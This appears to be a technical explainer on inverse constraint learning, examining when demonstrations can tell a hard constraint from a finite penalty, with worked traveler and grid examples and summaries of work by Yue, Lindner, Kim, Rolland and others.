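The fourth driver in the table shows one way the inference can fail. With a fine of 0.5 for each km/h above 100, going faster is worthwhile until the speed reaches 125. A learner who assumes a hard constraint reports a limit of 125, and the conditions hold exactly with c = v − 125 and λ = 0.5. But there is no limit at 125. The fine starts at 100, and 125 is the speed at which the gain from each additional km/h equals the fine for it.

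Penalties can also lead the integer program to put a constraint in the wrong place. Suppose neither X1 nor X2 is forbidden, but each carries a penalty of 0.6. Route A crosses both and is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the traveler takes route B, which is worth 1. From the farm, crossing X1 earns 1 more than going around before the penalty is subtracted, so the traveler still crosses. The program receives the same two demonstrations as before and reports that X1 is allowed and X2 is guaranteed to be forbidden, even though both cells carry the same penalty. Because it assumes that every constraint is hard, the program cannot represent two penalties that are each too small to change the route alone but large enough to change it together.

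A trip from the other side of the field could expose the mistake. If the traveler crosses X2 whenever that earns 1 more than going around, the program requires both cells to be allowed and at least one to be forbidden. This is impossible, so no hard constraint on cells explains all three trips. But practical versions of the method work around such contradictions. In the 2018 paper, when a demonstration enters a cell that the program had marked as guaranteed unsafe, Chou and colleagues remove the higher-reward trajectory that caused the conflict. The 2019 version looks for a constraint that agrees with as many higher-reward trajectories as possible. These rules are meant to handle errors from sampling, from the grid or from imperfect experts. Here they would discard route A, and the method would conclude that the whole field is open without explaining why the traveler refused to take A.

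If the penalties are large enough that the expert never incurs them, the demonstrations cannot contradict the assumption that every constraint is hard. The demonstrations avoid every penalized cell, and any trajectory with a higher reward must enter at least one of those cells, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The learner can therefore satisfy every condition in the program by marking exactly the penalized cells as forbidden, however many demonstrations it adds.

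## What further observations would separate a constraint from a penalty?

A penalty on field X keeps the traveler on route B only while it outweighs the extra reward on route A, whereas a prohibition keeps the traveler there however large that extra reward becomes. The extra reward never changes in a single environment, so the learner cannot observe this difference there. The difference can appear if the learner also watches the traveler when the rewards or the risks are different.

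### Raising the stakes

Suppose the expert acts optimally, the learner knows the rewards, and any penalty λ for a visit to X is the same in every environment. Let Δ be the gain from violation, which for the traveler is the reward on route A minus the reward on the best route that avoids X. An expert with a penalty enters X if Δ is greater than λ and stays out if Δ is smaller. So if the expert avoids X, either X is forbidden or the penalty is at least Δ. If the expert enters X, then X is not forbidden and the penalty is at most Δ.

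| Reward on A | Reward on B | Gain Δ | Traveler takes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | B | a ban, or a penalty of at least 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | B | a ban, or a penalty of at least 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | A | a penalty between 4 and 10 |

If the traveler had taken B in the last row too, a ban and a penalty of at least 10 would both remain possible. The learner could then test a gain of 100, but any finite series of tests has a largest gain, and a penalty above that gain fits the results as well as a ban does.

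The learner can also vary the risk. Any policy π that the expert rejects gives the bound λ ≥ [J(π) − J₀]/C(π), the same ratio that set the smallest sufficient penalty in one environment. If a traveler turns down a shortcut that gains 1 but strays into X once in a thousand trips, then entering X must either carry a penalty of at least 1,000 or be prohibited. Low risks let the learner test for large penalties without large rewards, but both the learner and the traveler must know the risk accurately. Any finite set of these tests has a largest ratio, and the tests cannot distinguish a penalty above that ratio from a prohibition.

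If only the task rewards change and they stay within a fixed range, even watching every possible task would not separate a constraint from a penalty. The crude bound on the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the rewards only through the width of that range, so any penalty above the bound leads to the same behavior as the constraint in every task.

Higher stakes can still provide strong evidence. In the noisy traveler example, a learner who thinks any penalty between 0 and 20 is equally likely needed around 65 million trips without a crossing to favor a ban by 20 to 1 under the original rewards. If the reward for route A is 20 instead of 2, two trips without a crossing favor a ban by about 26 to 1. But this result depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If penalties up to 1,000 are equally likely, the same two trips hardly change the odds, because most of the possible penalties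 exceed the gain.

These bounds all assume that the penalty is fixed and that the learner measures the rewards in the same units each time. If the traveler carries goods ten times as valuable but also minds crossing X ten times as much, the choice is the original one in different units, and the learner gains no new information from the test. The learner can also mistake a rule with an exception for a moderate penalty, because a traveler who may enter X only in an emergency stays out when little is at stake and goes in when a lot is.

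### When a learned penalty meets a new environment

Yue and colleagues use an example with changed rewards to argue that a learner should represent constraints explicitly. An unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe one has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe path. The learner explains this choice with a penalty of 1 + β, where β is any positive number. In a new environment, the unsafe path has a reward of 2 + β and the safe one 1 − β. The table shows the result for β = 0.5, with the paths labelled as routes A and B.

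| | Route A | Route A after a penalty of 1.5 | Route B | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | B | B |
| New environment | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A | B |

The gain from violation rises from 1 to 2, so the penalty of 1.5 no longer outweighs it. A penalty of 3 would have outweighed the gain in both environments. The original demonstrations are also consistent with that penalty, but they give the learner no reason to prefer it.

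In the grid version of the example, where a penalty of 3 kept the agent out of the forbidden cell, Yue and colleagues raise the goal reward from 10 to 20 and make movement less reliable in some cells. Going through the forbidden cell is then worth 6.8 after the penalty, while the detour is worth about 4.0. Raising the reward alone would have made the forbidden route worth more than the detour, which would then be worth 4.8.

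Their theorem gives a general condition for this failure. In the original environment, the expert's action beats the forbidden one by some margin under the penalized reward. The penalty fails in the new environment if the forbidden action gains more than this margin on the expert's action and also beats every other alternative. In the table, the margin is 0.5 and the relative gain is 1, because A gains 0.5 and B loses 0.5. New rewards, new transitions and changes in what the expert does afterward can all contribute to the relative gain.

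A learned hard constraint doesn't have this weakness, because no reward can compensate for breaking it. But the guarantee Yue and colleagues prove covers only actions that would earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. Their similarity assumption is that at least one such action exists. Suppose both fields are forbidden, and route C, which crosses Y, has a reward of 3 in the new environment. The original demonstrations gave no evidence about Y, so a learner who has inferred only a ban on X sends an agent across Y. The assumption holds, since route A has a higher reward than route B in both environments, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking route C. A learner also can't check beforehand which actions the guarantee covers, because that depends on what the expert would do in the new environment.

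Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7-by-7 grids, in which an agent walks from one corner to a goal in another and must avoid certain cells. In the original environments, the agent took a random action with a probability of 0.05, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the new ones, that probability was 0.1, and the rewards in the four grids were 2, 7, 7 and 15. Agents that used the learned penalties entered forbidden cells in the new environments. Agents that used the learned constraints stopped entering them, and their reward approached the expert's. Because the goal was the only source of reward, raising its reward to 15 multiplied the gain from a shorter path through forbidden cells by roughly 15, while the learned penalty stayed the same.

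They also raised the goal reward in smaller steps on one grid, this time with a small positive limit on the expected cost. The learned penalties kept the agent within the limit at goal rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but not at 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The penalties were therefore about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as the original environment required. The learned constraint was safe at all six rewards. In a simulated running robot, the learned penalties failed with a 10% increase in reward and some noise in the observations.

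The researchers trained every expert in these tests to obey a constraint. If the expert in the first example had followed a penalty of 1.5 instead, it would also have taken route A in the new environment, and a planner with a learned ban would have been more cautious than the expert it was imitating. Watching the expert in the new environment would distinguish the constraint from the penalty, but the experiments use the expert's performance there only as a standard for judging the learned agents.

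With a budget constraint, the size of a learned cost matters as well as its location, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. Yue and colleagues give an example in which entering a cell costs 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting, which scales all these numbers equally. The expert goes around the cell. A learned cost of 0.85 also exceeds the limit, so it explains the detour. In the new environment, the step into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected learned cost is then 0.765, which is within the limit, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which is not. The example requires an expert who never randomizes. An expert who randomized could go through the cell on 80% of trips, and the learner could infer from that share how large the cost was relative to the limit. Learned costs still have one advantage over learned penalties, since a change in the task reward doesn't alter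 the cost of an action.

### One penalty for several tasks

Changing the rewards can rule out every fixed penalty if the expert has a budget constraint. Suppose the traveler may cross X on up to a quarter of trips, and crosses it that often whether route A's reward is 2 or 3. A penalty can explain this mixture only by making routes A and B equally good. That requires a penalty of exactly 1 when the reward is 2 and exactly 2 when it is 3, so no fixed penalty explains both cases.

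Lindner and colleagues prove that when two experts share the same constraints but pursue different known rewards, there may be no single penalty function that makes both experts optimal when added to their rewards. Their proof uses one state and two actions, each of which may be chosen at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is an even split. One expert gets a reward of 1 for either action, and the other gets 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. For the even split to be optimal without a constraint, both actions must be equally good after the penalty. This requires equal penalties for the first expert, but the second expert needs a penalty on the second action that is larger by 1.

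This result doesn't extend to hard constraints. In a finite environment, each task has a smallest sufficient penalty, and a penalty above the largest of these is sufficient for every task. Demonstrations on two or more tasks can show that a budget constraint is not a fixed penalty, but they cannot show this for a hard constraint, however many tasks they cover.

Kim and colleagues write that the proposition does not apply to their method, because they scale the learned constraint differently for each task. In the example with two actions, they could give both experts the same cost function, with a cost of 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, but use a multiplier of 0 for the first expert and 1 for the second. Both experts are then indifferent between the actions, so the even split is optimal for each.

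Rescaling helps an algorithm find a shared constraint, but it removes the evidence a learner needs to tell whether the expert has a constraint or a penalty. If the penalty may grow whenever the gain does, a traveler who avoids X at a gain of 1, 10 and 1,000 might have a larger penalty each time, which would produce the same behavior as a ban in those tasks.

The test for a budget constraint also works with noisy experts. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a traveler capped at 25% of trips on route A and a traveler with a penalty of about 1.79 on X chose each route equally often. If the reward for route A rises to 3, the capped traveler still takes it on 25% of trips, while the penalized traveler takes it on about 47%.

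### What several tasks reveal about location

Tasks with different rewards also help the learner find out where a constraint applies. A lemma by Kim and colleagues gives conditions under which such tasks identify the cost function. It treats each expert's occupancy measure as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. If every expert uses the whole allowance, these points all lie on the boundary between the policies that obey the constraint and those that don't. Enough points determine the boundary's orientation, which gives the cost function.

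The lemma requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which would be 392 for a 7-by-7 grid with eight actions. None of the experts may be a mixture of the others. Each must also lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, so it must sometimes take every available action. The result gives the cost only up to scale. (It also leaves open a constant added to every cost, because all occupancy measures have the same total.)

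An expert under a hard constraint never takes a forbidden action, so it can't meet the interior condition. Even under a budget constraint, the condition is difficult for an optimal expert to meet. A traveler with a cap on X who takes each of the three routes some of the time must find B and C equally good, so only route A can offer extra reward. A learner who knows the reward could already tell that the constraint concerns X. The duality argument extends this to any finite environment, where an optimal expert can meet the interior condition only if every policy earns the same penalized return.

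Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are quite strong, and they also prove a more practical guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution and the learner sees enough of them, an agent trained with the learned constraint will, on average over new tasks from it, violate the true constraint only slightly more than the experts and earn almost as much reward. The guarantee does not cover a task with much higher stakes than the distribution usually produces. An expert whose penalty exceeds all the usual gains would also look the same in the demonstrations as an expert with a ban.

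In the maze experiment, a network trained on a single task inferred walls that did not exist, while a network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real ones. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work. More tasks helped because a path through an opening in one task shows that there is no wall there, even if the experts in the other tasks had no reason to use it. Similarly, a single task in which the traveler takes route C would show that field Y is open.

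### Changing the transitions

Experts who share a reward but act in environments with different transition probabilities can reveal more about that reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study noisy experts who maximize reward plus entropy. For such an expert, with the weight on entropy set to 1,

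r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s) is the total of reward and entropy that the expert can expect from state s. The learner observes π and knows P but not V. Any choice of V gives a reward that fits, so one environment leaves one unknown number per state. A second environment gives another equation for the same r(s, a), with a different P and its own V. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. Rolland and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward, except for an added constant, if and only if the matrix of their coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The highest possible rank is 2|S|, but adding a constant to every reward never changes behavior, so one unknown must always remain. Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors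 can be enough too.

If the expert has a fixed penalty, the reward in these equations is r − λc. A learner who recovers this reward and knows the task reward r can subtract one from the other to find the penalty. In principle, this works for a penalty of any finite size, but it requires the exact probability of every action, so measuring a large penalty still takes an enormous record of the expert's behavior. A hard constraint makes the probability of a violation zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which no finite reward can match.

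A learner can also use the equations to detect a budget constraint. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so the equations may have no solution if the experts' effective penalties differ between environments. If there is no solution, no fixed reward explains both experts.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough in any environment with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. A traveler who enjoys sunshine enjoys it equally on every route, so the choice of route can't reveal that preference. This limit doesn't affect the question about field X, because a penalty for crossing the field depends on the route.

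Small changes in the transitions can expose a wrong reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if rewards may take any form, there are two sets of transition probabilities, arbitrarily close to the original ones, that together rule out every reward except the true one plus a constant. The theorem requires the reward to give the right behavior for every constraint limit, including no constraint. So a reward learned in one environment generally won't transfer to all nearby ones.

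A learner who can choose where to watch the expert may need fewer demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner first observes the expert under each available set of transition probabilities, then chooses the ones that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward. The same idea applies to the traveler. If the penalty is known to lie between 4 and 10, a test with a gain of 7 divides the range in half, while a test with a gain of 2 adds no information. If the traveler has never crossed X, only a test with a higher gain than all the earlier ones can add information.

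### Experts with different preferences

Observing several experts might provide a range of stakes without changing the environment. If three travelers would gain 1, 4 and 10 from crossing X and none of them does, a penalty they all share must be at least 10. The learner has to assume that they share it and, since nobody takes route A, has to use their choices elsewhere to estimate each traveler's gain.

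*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* learns from such a population. In its main experiment, simulated experts crossed a grid containing grass, rocks and water. Half preferred grass and half preferred rocks, and none could enter the water. The method received 20 trips without labels showing which type of expert had made each one. It sorted the trips into two groups, estimated each group's preferences, and added shared constraints one at a time, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary cells that no expert had visited.

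The experiment doesn't test whether the water was forbidden or penalized. The method can represent only hard constraints, which the paper lists as a limitation. Both types of expert also had a negative preference for water, which the method learned too, so they had a reason to avoid the water even without the ban.

There is also little evidence that modeling the different preferences improved the inferred constraints. Over 50 repetitions with mixed experts, a version that assumed a single set of preferences found 93.5% of the forbidden cells, compared with 95.5% for the version that allowed two. Of the cells they marked as forbidden, 85.7% and 86.9% respectively actually were. These differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Both versions received the same mixed demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a varied group of experts reveals more than a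 uniform one.
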